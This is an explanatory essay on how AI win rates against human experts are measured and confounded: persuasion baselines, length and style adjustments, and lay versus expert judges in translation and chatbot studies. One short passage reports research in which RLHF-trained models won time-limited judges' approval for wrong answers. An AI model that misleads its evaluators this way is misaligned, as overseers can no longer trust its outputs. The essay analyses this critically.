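There were several kinds of human persuader, including debaters and canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and could choose the policies they expected to argue best. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

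| Persuaders | Top prize | Paid preparation | Live practice | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | £10 | none | none | 4.7 |
| Best online workers from a tournament | £1,000 | none | 3 hours | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | £1,000 | none | none | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | £1,000 | about 8 hours | 1.5 hours | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | £1,000 | about 16 hours | 7 hours | 9.7 |

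AI moved opinions by about 14 points in the studies with the online workers and debaters. It beat the online workers by 8.2 points but the coached debaters by 4.1, half as much. The groups differed in talent, preparation and pay, so the table can't show how much each contributed to the smaller lead.

The coaching is easier to assess because 43 of the debaters took part both before and after it. Over two four-hour sessions, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their past conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be chance.

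The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length. It had been writing 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the AI's advantage over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

The coached experts were about as persuasive as the AI when both wrote the same amount at the same speed. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the number of claims it could fit into a conversation. Whether that should count as expert ability depends on the purpose. A campaign that wants to change minds by text may reasonably value an assistant that writes five times as much. But if "better than experts" means better judgment about what to argue, the comparison at equal length and speed is more relevant.

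These findings do not transfer directly to written answers. More claims made a conversation more persuasive whether or not they were accurate, so a persuasive text needn't be a good answer. The debaters also had to reply in a live chat, where they couldn't spend an hour on each message or paste in prepared text, while a physician answering a written question could take an hour if the researchers allowed it. Extra time might therefore help experts more in written work than coaching helped the debaters.

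### Typical work and the best work

Hurried human answers may still be a fair baseline, because real experts are usually in a hurry. Ayers and colleagues cite an estimate that each electronic message from a patient adds 2.3 minutes of work in the health record. A patient who writes to a busy clinic won't receive what its best doctor could write in an afternoon. If the question is whether a model's reply is better than the one the patient would otherwise get, a polished baseline would make the model look worse than it should.

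Hurried human answers can be a fair baseline if experts are ordinarily that hurried. Replies from a clinic's message system meet this condition, but Reddit posts don't, because they show how volunteers answer strangers. The contracts professors are an intermediate case, because they wrote their answers for the study but under instructions meant to imitate a busy office hour. The model should also be tested as people would ordinarily use it, so researchers shouldn't pick the best of dozens of answers if users will see only the first.

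Win rates against typical human answers can support claims about typical work. A model's replies could be better than those patients usually get, and that could be important, even if any of the doctors could have beaten the model with another ten minutes. Calling a model "expert level" suggests that it matches what experts are capable of, so that claim needs a baseline of experts working under good conditions.

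*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan and interpret research experiments, shows how much effort such a baseline takes. It recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience, many from leading AI companies and universities, and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant. The best attempt at each task became the human baseline.

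Keeping only the best human attempt prevents one person's poor performance from lowering the baseline, but it also raises the baseline when someone gets lucky. For a fair comparison, researchers would also have to give the model several attempts and keep its best one.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes placing AI systems on the whole range of human performance rather than comparing them with a single point such as "average person" or "expert". This would make the studies above easier to interpret. The AI's lead over people was more complete in persuasion than in contract law, where the best professor roughly matched the models. In the persuasion study, none of the 318 individual estimates for the online workers and debaters exceeded the AI's average.

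### Checking a baseline

Readers can only judge a human baseline if researchers describe it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out what AI developers should report about tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Three of its requirements concern human baselines and apply equally to win rates. A report should describe who the people were and how researchers recruited them; how well they did and how their test differed from the AI's; and how researchers elicited their performance, including details such as time, resources and incentives.

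The Reddit study partly meets the first requirement. Readers know that verified physicians wrote the answers and that the researchers drew the exchanges at random, but they don't know the physicians' specialties, experience or command of English. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London noted that poor English could have lowered the scores for both quality and empathy.

The study does better on the second point. It gives the physicians' scores with margins of error and the length of their answers, and it acknowledges that forum questions may differ from those that patients send their own doctors. It says much less about how the aims of a volunteer posting in a public thread differ from those of a chatbot built to answer one user at length.

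The third requirement is the hardest to meet, because the researchers didn't elicit the answers themselves. Nobody recorded how long a physician spent on an answer or whether they consulted anything. McCaslin and colleagues stress that their standard covers how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, and better reporting couldn't have fixed this baseline.

Researchers could pay physicians to answer the same 195 questions twice, first in the few minutes they would have in a clinic, and then with an hour, reference materials and the judges' criteria. The first win rate would measure the model against ordinary practice, and the second against something closer to what physicians can do.

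## Do judges reward length, formatting and tone over substance?

A client who is given the same legal advice with clear headings and as one long paragraph will probably prefer the headings, which is sensible because they make the advice easier to use. The client may also prefer a lawyer who states a filing deadline confidently to one who admits to being unsure. But if the confident lawyer has the date wrong, the confident tone does harm because it discourages the client from checking.

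A style feature, such as headings or a confident tone, is a confound when it raises judges' preference for an answer without raising the quality that the win rate is supposed to measure. Whether a feature is a confound therefore depends on the claim, and not every stylistic preference is a bias. Good layout is part of quality if the claim is that a model produces documents clients can use, but it is a confound if the claim is that the model knows the law as well as a lawyer does. The GDPval judges who liked Claude's formatted files may have judged the files correctly but learned little about Claude's professional knowledge.

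A few features are clearly separate from the quality of the text. For example, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a public arena that adjusts its ratings for how long each answer took to load. Citations are harder to classify, because a clinician may reasonably prefer an answer that can be checked, and a citation that supports the claim is surely part of a good medical answer. However, *MedArena* (2026), which compares models by clinicians' preferences, includes the presence of citations in its list of stylistic features, along with headers and bold text.

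Length is harder to separate from substance than formatting or tone, because the extra words in a longer answer may be useful material, repetition or both. If judges reward repetition, it confounds the win rate.

### Early evidence on length and confidence

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind Med-PaLM 2, asked in *A Long Way to Go* how much of the improvement from RLHF was just length. They trained small language models on three collections of preferences, including the WebGPT comparisons. On the WebGPT questions, RLHF increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the reward model scored the new answers higher.

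The researchers then sorted the answers into narrow bands of length and measured how much the score had risen within each band. Improvement within bands accounted for only 2% of the total gain for WebGPT, 27% for a collection of conversations and 53% for technical questions. The rest came from longer answers.

They also tried replacing the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On the WebGPT questions, model judges preferred the length-trained model's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with ordinary RLHF.

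A preference for longer answers can't alone explain the length-trained model's win rate. Its answers averaged only 118 tokens, about half as many as ordinary RLHF produced. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the average rose to 141 tokens, but the win rate was only 48%. Training for length must have changed something else about the answers too. The experiment is better evidence that a crude training target can produce an impressive win rate than that judges favor longer answers.

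Confident wording is more worrying than length because it can hide mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound cautious in some cases and authoritative in others. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

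| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. They missed errors even though they were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked only about sixty answers for each instruction, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance, but the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large for that.

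Another group of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, and answers that seemed more assertive tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match). Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness may raise the ratings, or people may perceive an answer as more assertive because it is good.

These judges were lay people, and experts may be harder to fool. In the contracts study, a confident tone made no measurable difference to the professors' choices, although length did.

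### Lawyers and longer memos

The best recent experiment on length comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It had Claude Opus 4.6 do 30 tasks typical of large law firms, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief, each at three levels of quality, labelled excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions set the level for six traits at once, including completeness, precision and willingness to take a position. Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, then compared the results.

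The lawyers preferred the version from the higher level 66.9% of the time. But that version was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a judge who always picked the longer text would have chosen it far more often than the lawyers did. The median comparison took less than two minutes, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the lawyers may have saved time by relying on shortcuts such as length.

To find out, the researchers reversed the difference in length. They kept each excellent text and had Claude write the weaker one again, under the same quality instructions but with a new target length:

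target length = 2 × (length of excellent text) − (length of original weaker text)

If the excellent text had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new weaker text would have about 1,400, making the excellent text 400 words shorter than its rival instead of 400 words longer. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs, all based on pairs they had judged before. The excellent texts had won 70.3% of the original comparisons, but they won 43.7% against the longer rivals.

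A simple calculation divides the original lead into two parts. Let L be the number of percentage points that being longer adds to a text's win rate, and Q the number that the excellent text gains from everything else. Then

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 13.3, and adding them gives Q = 7.0. If the two texts had been the same length, the excellent one would have won about 57% of the time. About two thirds of its original lead was therefore associated with length. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for Q of 0.7 to 13.2 points.

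The calculation assumes that rewriting the weaker text changed only its length, and Yang and colleagues warn that this may not be true. Claude may have added useful analysis, in which case some lawyers switched for good reasons and the calculation overstates the effect of length. If Claude instead added padding that the lawyers disliked, the calculation understates the effect. The researchers also didn't independently establish that each excellent text was better than its rival. They relied on the instructions, an experienced lawyer's review of the method, and a check in which GPT-5.4 preferred excellent texts to good ones 69 times out of 100.

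The lawyers may have used length as a shortcut for judging quality. In the original comparisons, the longer text did about as well when the gap was under 337 words (64.0%) as when it was over 962 (65.7%), so the lawyers seem to have responded more to which text was longer than to how much longer it was. If longer texts had won because they contained more useful material, we might expect much longer texts to win more often than slightly longer ones. But extra material may also bring diminishing returns, so this is only weak evidence.

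The experiment is only a rough guide to comparisons with experts, because both texts in each pair came from a model. If length has a similar effect there, a model whose answers were no better than the experts' but clearly longer would win about 63% of the time (plausible range 56% to 71%). Gemini's 76% against the law professors is above that range. Length is a bigger concern for the smaller OpenScholar model, which won only 51% of its comparisons and whose answers were about two thirds longer than the experts'.

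### The style that training leaves behind

Answers by models and people differ in more than length. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models continue the openings of human-written essays, news articles, stories, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. They used base models, which had learned only to continue text, and versions of the same models trained further to act as assistants. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original.

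Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 98.5% of the assistants' continuations and only 9.2% of the base models'. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. The further training that turns base models into assistants therefore leaves a recognisable style that is largely unrelated to length. When judges compare a model's answer with a person's, the model's answer nearly always has this style and the person's usually doesn't.

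A detector's success doesn't show that people notice the style or like it. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) provides some evidence that people like model-written prose. Readers compared scientific texts with versions rewritten by a model and tended to prefer the rewritten versions, especially for clarity and excitement, though they preferred the original in a substantial share of cases and often had no clear preference. Rewriting is meant to preserve the content, so most of this preference presumably comes from the prose. Greater clarity improves a scientific text, but greater excitement may not, particularly if the findings are dull.

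Formatting alone may matter less to people than critics of win rates assume. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair using markdown (codes for headings, bold text and bullet points) and the other in plain prose. They chose markdown in 57% of 60 judgments, which could easily be chance. Four of the study's five model judges favoured markdown far more strongly.

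### Holding style constant

The simplest control is to match the lengths of the answers. Researchers can give the model a word limit, as in the contracts study and the study of cancer questions, or they can count only the pairs that are about equally long. But a word limit means testing answers that the model wouldn't ordinarily write. Counting only matched pairs keeps the answers unchanged but may leave very few pairs. In the Reddit study, for example, few physicians wrote as much as ChatGPT, and those who did were probably unusual in other ways.

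Changing the length of a text also changes other things about it. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) shortened the model's training texts to test whether their length explained the results. The cuts also removed hedges, clarifying questions and lists, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of length.

Regression, which the contracts study also used, lets researchers keep all the pairs. Once they have fitted a formula to the judges' choices, they can estimate what the judges would have chosen if the styles had been the same. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied this to AlpacaEval, a test in which a model judge compares answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Their formula is

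P(model wins) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(D/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γ]

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The formula has three terms:

- θₘ − θ_b is the difference in strength between the model and the baseline.
- φ × tanh(D/s) is the effect of length. D is how much longer the model's answer is, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the strength of the effect. The tanh function levels off, so beyond a certain point extra length adds almost nothing.
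- (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γ accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, γ, which may affect the model and the baseline differently.

After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all the instructions to get the length-controlled win rate.

To illustrate the calculation, suppose a model and a group of experts answer 200 questions. Each of the model's answers is either one unit longer than the expert's (d = 1) or one unit shorter (d = −1).

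| Model's answer | Comparisons | Model's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer (d = 1) | 160 | 120 | 75% |
| Shorter (d = −1) | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| All | 200 | 140 | 70% |

The simplest regression is

log-odds of a win = a + b × d

where a is the model's advantage at equal length and b is the effect of length. A 75% win rate means odds of 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so a + b = 1.10. A 50% win rate means even odds, whose logarithm is 0, so a − b = 0. Both a and b are therefore 0.55. At equal length d is 0, which leaves log-odds of 0.55, and 1/(1 + e^(−0.55)) is about 0.63. The raw win rate of 70% becomes a length-adjusted win rate of 63%. Researchers who want to adjust for headings or bold text as well add a similar term for each.

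Adjusting for length made AlpacaEval much harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told a version of GPT-4 to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers, and when they told it to give as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. After the adjustment, these figures became 41.9% and 51.6%. The adjusted scores also ranked models more like the public voters on Chatbot Arena did, with the correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98. This closer match suggests that the adjustment removed the model judge's stronger preference for length than the voters had. It can't show whether the voters themselves favored length too much, because the Arena's ranking didn't yet adjust for length.

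Later that year, the Arena's operators applied the same idea to the human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a Bradley–Terry regression with terms for length and the number of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, the formula divides the difference between the two answers by their total, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

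Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, while the other three were between 0.019 and 0.031. At that size, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time if the two models were equally strong. Many models on the leaderboard had similar scores, so even a modest effect could change their ranks. With the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

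The Arena's team has kept changing the method. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emojis and emotional tone to the list of features. In August 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators found that style had different effects on answers based on web searches, so they went back to the unadjusted formula for the search leaderboard. An adjustment estimated from chatbot votes may therefore not suit legal memos or medical advice.

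Developers have good reason to care about what voters like. In April 2025, the Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that a version of its Llama 4 model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Researchers can have an editor give both answers the same format, tone and approximate length, without adding or removing claims, instead of adjusting the votes. Other experts check that the content is unchanged, and new judges compare the rewritten answers. If a model wins 70% of the original comparisons and 55% of the rewritten ones, style probably accounts for much of its lead. The contracts study used a very mild version of this method when it standardised the typography.

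An editor can easily change an answer's content, for example by correcting an expert's slip, making a vague sentence precise or deleting a hedge that mattered. If the editor is a language model, it will probably change the expert's answer more than the evaluated model's, because the evaluated model's answer is already close to the editor's style.

Anand and colleagues may have found another way to remove a model's style. They identified a pattern in the models' internal activity that distinguished assistants from base models, and suppressed it while the assistants wrote. For 8 of the 11 assistants they tested, the share of texts that Pangram flagged as AI-written fell by at least 73 percentage points, and the texts seemed to remain relevant and coherent. Judges could compare experts' answers with a model's answers written with and without this suppression. Researchers would have to check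 that the suppression hadn't also changed the facts and reasoning, and they could only use this method on models whose internals they can access.

Yang and colleagues reversed the difference in length by deliberately creating pairs in which the weaker answer is longer. This has an advantage over both regression and matching, because such pairs may hardly exist otherwise. To use the method with experts, researchers could ask the model for an answer that is shorter than the expert's by as much as its original answer was longer, or pay the expert to write a longer one. The second option would also test whether the expert had more to say.

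### How an adjusted win rate can mislead

An adjustment for length can make a model look worse than it is, because longer answers may contain more useful material. Suppose half of the effect of length in the invented example came from such material. The adjustment should then remove only the other half, lowering the win rate from 70% to about 67% instead of 63%. The right share can't be worked out from the votes alone, so someone has to examine what the longer answers add and whether it is correct and useful.

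Adjusting for length can also inflate the win rate of a model that gives poor answers. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The unadjusted win rate was 3.7%. Because the short answers were also the losing ones, a simple regression attributed the losses to length and estimated a win rate of 25.9%. A safeguard that limits the length term reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted rate.

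The same thing could happen by accident with experts. A physician may write a short answer because they don't know much about the question. The regression would adjust for the answer's length as if the physician had only been brief, and so would raise their score to that of a longer answer they couldn't have written.

Unmeasured style, such as the smoother sentences that the contracts study's regression may have missed, can cause the opposite error and leave a model looking better than it is. This problem is particularly serious in comparisons with people. If every answer by the model is smoother than every answer by an expert, no regression can separate the effect of smoothness from the effect of who wrote the answer. In the invented example, smoothness could explain the model's entire remaining lead, from 50% to 63%. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. Researchers would need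 some polished answers by experts or some rough ones by the model.

Even when a program can count features, their effects are hard to separate. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 27% higher odds of winning when bold text was the only feature in the regression. The figure fell to 19% when the regression included other kinds of formatting, and to 11% when it also included length and language. An 11% increase in odds would raise a 50% win rate to about 53%.

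A varied vocabulary had the strongest clear link to winning, raising the odds by 17%. It was almost unrelated to length, and earlier adjustments had left it out. It is hard to classify as style or substance, because it may come from elegant writing or from covering more ideas.

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, and one fell by 48. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside tests and found no good evidence that the adjusted one was closer to the models' real abilities. They therefore recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. This practice would also suit comparisons with experts. In the invented example, the developer would report both 70% and 63%, along with how much longer the model's answers were and what the extra words contained.

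## Does it matter who the human judges are?

Machine translation researchers argued about whether the choice of judges matters years before anyone compared chatbots with lawyers or doctors. In March 2018, a Microsoft team announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. By August, two other groups had tested the same translations with different judges, and both concluded that the human translations were better.

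### Microsoft's claim of parity

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) used news articles from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual contest for translation systems. Bilingual crowdworkers saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, and human translations that Microsoft had commissioned averaged 68.5.

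The team had defined human parity as no statistically significant difference, so it claimed parity. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove equality, but these averages were half a point apart and each came from at least 1,827 ratings, so sample size probably wasn't the problem.

The team also excluded crowdworkers who failed to spot deliberately damaged translations, repeated the test with different sentences, and withheld the human translations from the people who built the system. It said that the result might not extend to other subjects or languages.

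The judges' skill is harder to assess. Hassan and colleagues complained that many crowdworkers who produce translations seem to have "only a rudimentary grasp of one of the languages". But their own judges were also crowdworkers, and *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) points out that the Microsoft paper gives no details of how the team selected them or how well they knew the two languages.

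### Single sentences and whole articles

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked eight professional translators with nearly 14 years' experience on average to compare the same human and machine translations. The translators could choose the better of two versions or call a tie. Four of them had the Chinese text and judged which version conveyed its meaning better. The other four, all native English speakers, saw only the English and judged which version was better written. The translators judged both single sentences and whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences.

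| What the translators saw | Preferred the human version | Preferred the machine's | Machine's win rate, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences, with the Chinese | 86 | 103 | 54% |
| Whole articles, with the Chinese | 104 | 74 | 42% |
| Single sentences, English only | 106 | 66 | 38% |
| Whole articles, English only | 99 | 44 | 31% |

Even professionals didn't prefer the human translations when they judged single sentences against the Chinese original. Overturning Microsoft's result therefore required expert judges who could see enough of the text to use their expertise.

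One article was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". Microsoft's system, which translated each sentence separately, called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A judge who sees only one of those sentences can't notice that the name keeps changing.

The evidence for this effect is good but not overwhelming. When translators could see the Chinese text, the machine's win rate was 13 points lower for whole articles than for single sentences. The margin of error would be about 10 points either way if every judgment were independent, but it is somewhat wider because several translators judged the same articles. Agreement between translators was also low, at 0.13 to 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

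Läubli and colleagues were surprised that the judges who saw only the English favoured the human versions most strongly, because fluent English was supposed to be the machine's strength. They suggest that the other judges, most of whom were native Chinese speakers, may have been more tolerant of English that followed the Chinese closely. If so, the win rate can depend on the judges' native language as well as their professional skill.

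### Translators and other bilingual people

Toral and colleagues examined the choice of texts as well as the judges. Half the sentences in Microsoft's test were originally written in English. A person had translated them into Chinese for the contest, and Microsoft's system then translated them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, so it should be easier for a machine to translate. The results fit this explanation. The human translations clearly beat the machine's on articles originally written in Chinese, but the machine was slightly ahead on those originally written in English, by a margin small enough that it could be due to chance.

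The choice of texts can't explain everything, because Läubli and colleagues used only articles originally written in Chinese, and their judges still didn't prefer the human translations of single sentences.

To test the effect of skill, Toral and colleagues had two professional translators and three other bilingual people rank the same translations. The non-professionals were language-technology researchers, like many judges of the WMT contest. All five judges saw the sentences in their original order, with the neighbouring Chinese sentences. Toral and colleagues then converted the rankings into strength scores, similar in principle to Elo ratings.

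The human translations led Microsoft's by 1.05 points among the professionals and by 0.38 among the non-professionals, and the smaller lead was not statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with one another more often, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.25 compared with 0.13. Toral and colleagues take this as a sign that non-professionals overlook subtle differences between translations.

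That is plausible, but five judges are a very small sample, and one strict or lenient judge could account for much of the difference. All three non-professionals were native Chinese speakers, while one of the two professionals was a native English speaker, so native language could also explain some of the difference.

### Asking judges to mark the errors

The most convincing evidence about judges comes from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), which had crowdworkers and professional translators rate translations from the 2020 WMT contest on the same 0-to-6 scale. A separate group of professionals highlighted each error, up to five per segment (roughly a sentence), and classified it by type and severity instead of giving an overall rating.

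The researchers then converted the errors into a score. A major error, such as a mistranslation, normally added 5 points, a minor imperfection added 1, and a segment too garbled to analyse added 25. The score is the average per segment, so lower is better. The table shows four of the ten sets of Chinese–English translations, with their ranks in brackets.

| Translation | Crowdworkers' rating | Professionals' rating | Professionals' error score |
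|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) | 3.43 (1st) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) | 3.62 (2nd) |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) | 5.03 (3rd) |
| THUNLP (machine) | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) | 5.34 (7th) |

The crowdworkers and the professionals used the same scale on the same translations, so the difference between their ratings is mostly due to the judges. The crowdworkers gave higher marks to everything and hardly distinguished between the translations. They gave their highest rating to a machine translation system that the professionals ranked seventh. In the contest's official evaluation, which also used crowdworkers for this language pair, Human B had come last of the nine translations rated.

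Judging by the error scores, the crowdworkers were probably missing serious accuracy errors. Human A and VolcTrans were almost level on minor errors, and major errors accounted for nearly all of the 1.6-point gap between them. About three quarters of the gap came from accuracy rather than fluency. A judge who doesn't check a machine translation closely against the original can easily overrate one that has serious mistakes in otherwise tidy English.

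An error score doesn't fully measure quality, because a translation can be free of errors and still be dull to read. Professional translators may also share habits that other readers don't care about. But these judges didn't know which translations were human, and a mistranslation is hard to dismiss as a matter of professional taste.

### Machines under the stricter test

Human translators ranked first again in 2020 under the error-marking method, but machines later overtook them under the same method. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, collected the results of WMT evaluations that used it between 2022 and 2024. A human translation came first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. That year, two human translations from English into German came 6th and 9th out of 19. The human translation came 8th of 15 from English into Spanish and 2nd of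 15 from Japanese into Chinese.

The critics of Microsoft's claim were therefore right about the system they tested, but their results did not show that machines would always fall short. Their stricter methods make the later results more credible, because they rule out lenient judging as the reason the machines win.

The machines may have beaten human translators whose work fell below the standard of the best in their profession. Between 19% and 87% of the human-translated segments contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. The 87% was for a Chinese-to-English translation that came 12th out of 16 in 2023.

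The contest has since become more demanding. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report that professional annotators judged that year's translations, and that the texts were whole documents of several paragraphs, drawn from more complex material than before. Kim and colleagues conclude from the 2024 and 2025 contests that systems based on language models can match or exceed human translation on standard tests.

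### What lay judges miss

Similar problems arose when researchers began to evaluate chatbots. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models to imitate ChatGPT. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's, but the models' factual ability had barely improved. The models had learned ChatGPT's style without its knowledge, and the crowdworkers mostly didn't notice.

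In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji planted flaws in machine-written answers to see how judges would react. Judges rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji also found low agreement between crowdworkers and experts. This doesn't show which group was right, but it means researchers can't replace experts with cheaper crowdworkers and expect the same win rate.

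Accuracy has some effect on lay judges' ratings. *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an experiment in which people rated medical answers by doctors and by a language model, but couldn't tell which were which. They rated the model's accurate answers highest, so they must have noticed something that correlated with accuracy. But they rated its inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, so a model that gave inaccurate answers could have reached parity in a comparison with those doctors.

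Training can make the problem worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that RLHF made judges working under a time limit more likely to approve of a model's answers, but didn't make the answers correct more often. The judges were therefore more likely to approve of wrong answers after the training. Human experts get no such training, so these mistakes mostly favour the model.

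Lay judges and experts can also disagree about which side wins. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* summarises a study, by a different Kim and colleagues, that compared ChatGPT's and sleep specialists' answers to questions about sleep. Lay people found ChatGPT's answers more helpful and more empathetic. Professionals also found ChatGPT's answers more empathetic, but they found the specialists' answers more helpful.

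When the two groups differ like this, a pooled win rate depends on how many of each the researchers recruited. Suppose lay judges prefer the model 65% of the time and experts 40% of the time. The same answers would win about 53% of the time with equal numbers of each, and 60% with four lay judges for every expert. Researchers should report the two rates separately so that readers can use the one that suits the claim. For example, lay judges' preferences are good evidence that an explanation is clear to lay people, but not that it is true.

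### Readers of fiction

Fiction is a harder case, because there is no fact to check and it isn't obvious that experts should decide which writing is better. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty et al., 2025) compared short passages by writers from graduate creative-writing programmes with passages by AI models, all in the styles of well-known authors. Expert and lay readers judged the passages without knowing the source.

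When the researchers only prompted the models to imitate an author, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, while lay readers had no such clear preference. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's books, or trained it further on those texts, the experts preferred the model's passages for both writing quality and resemblance to the author's style.

The experts may have reached their original verdict because they noticed weaknesses, such as clichés, that lay readers overlooked, or because they recognised that the prose was AI-written and marked it down for that reason. Detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, so the fine-tuned passages were probably harder for people to recognise too.

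But prejudice can't be the whole explanation. Disguising a machine's text could stop the experts from penalising it for its origin, but it wouldn't make them prefer text they otherwise considered worse. The fine-tuned passages must therefore have been good by the experts' standards. Their earlier verdict on the prompted models' prose was a poor guide to what a model could write with different training.

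Lay readers' judgments are probably more useful to a publisher who wants to know what will sell, and those readers hardly distinguished between the human passages and the prompted models'. Testing the claim that a model writes as well as trained writers requires expert judges, because the claim is about a standard that those writers have spent years learning.

### When judges know or guess the source

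Blinding protects a comparison only if judges can't recognise the model's answers, and often they can. GDPval's judges, for example, could have noticed one developer's fondness for em dashes. A simple formula shows how such leaks change the result:

observed win rate = (1 − s) × u + s × v

Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons when the judge doesn't recognise its answer and 40% when the judge does. If judges recognise the model's answer half the time, the observed win rate is 50%, which would make a real lead look like a tie. If judges were instead impressed by AI, recognising the model's answer would inflate its win rate.

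Researchers can ask judges to guess the source after each comparison, which gives a rough idea of s. Discarding the comparisons in which the judge guessed correctly can introduce a new bias. Judges may guess that an answer came from a machine because they thought it was bad, so discarding those cases would remove some of the model's deserved losses.

A better approach is to assign labels at random. Some judges see the correct labels, some see them swapped and some see none. Since the texts don't change, any difference in the results comes from the labels. The experiment with labelled legal documents used the same principle and found a clear preference for documents labelled as human-written.

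Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people rated the usefulness of advice from an expert and from an AI on a seven-point scale. They rated the expert's advice 0.28 points higher when they knew the source and the AI's advice 0.11 points higher when they didn't, though the second difference could be due to chance. Disclosure therefore shifted the comparison by about 0.4 points, which is small on this scale but enough to change whose advice was rated higher.

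*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* describes an experiment that attributed health advice to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. The named source explained only about 3% of the variation in how credible people found the advice, and about 1% in whether they thought someone should follow it.

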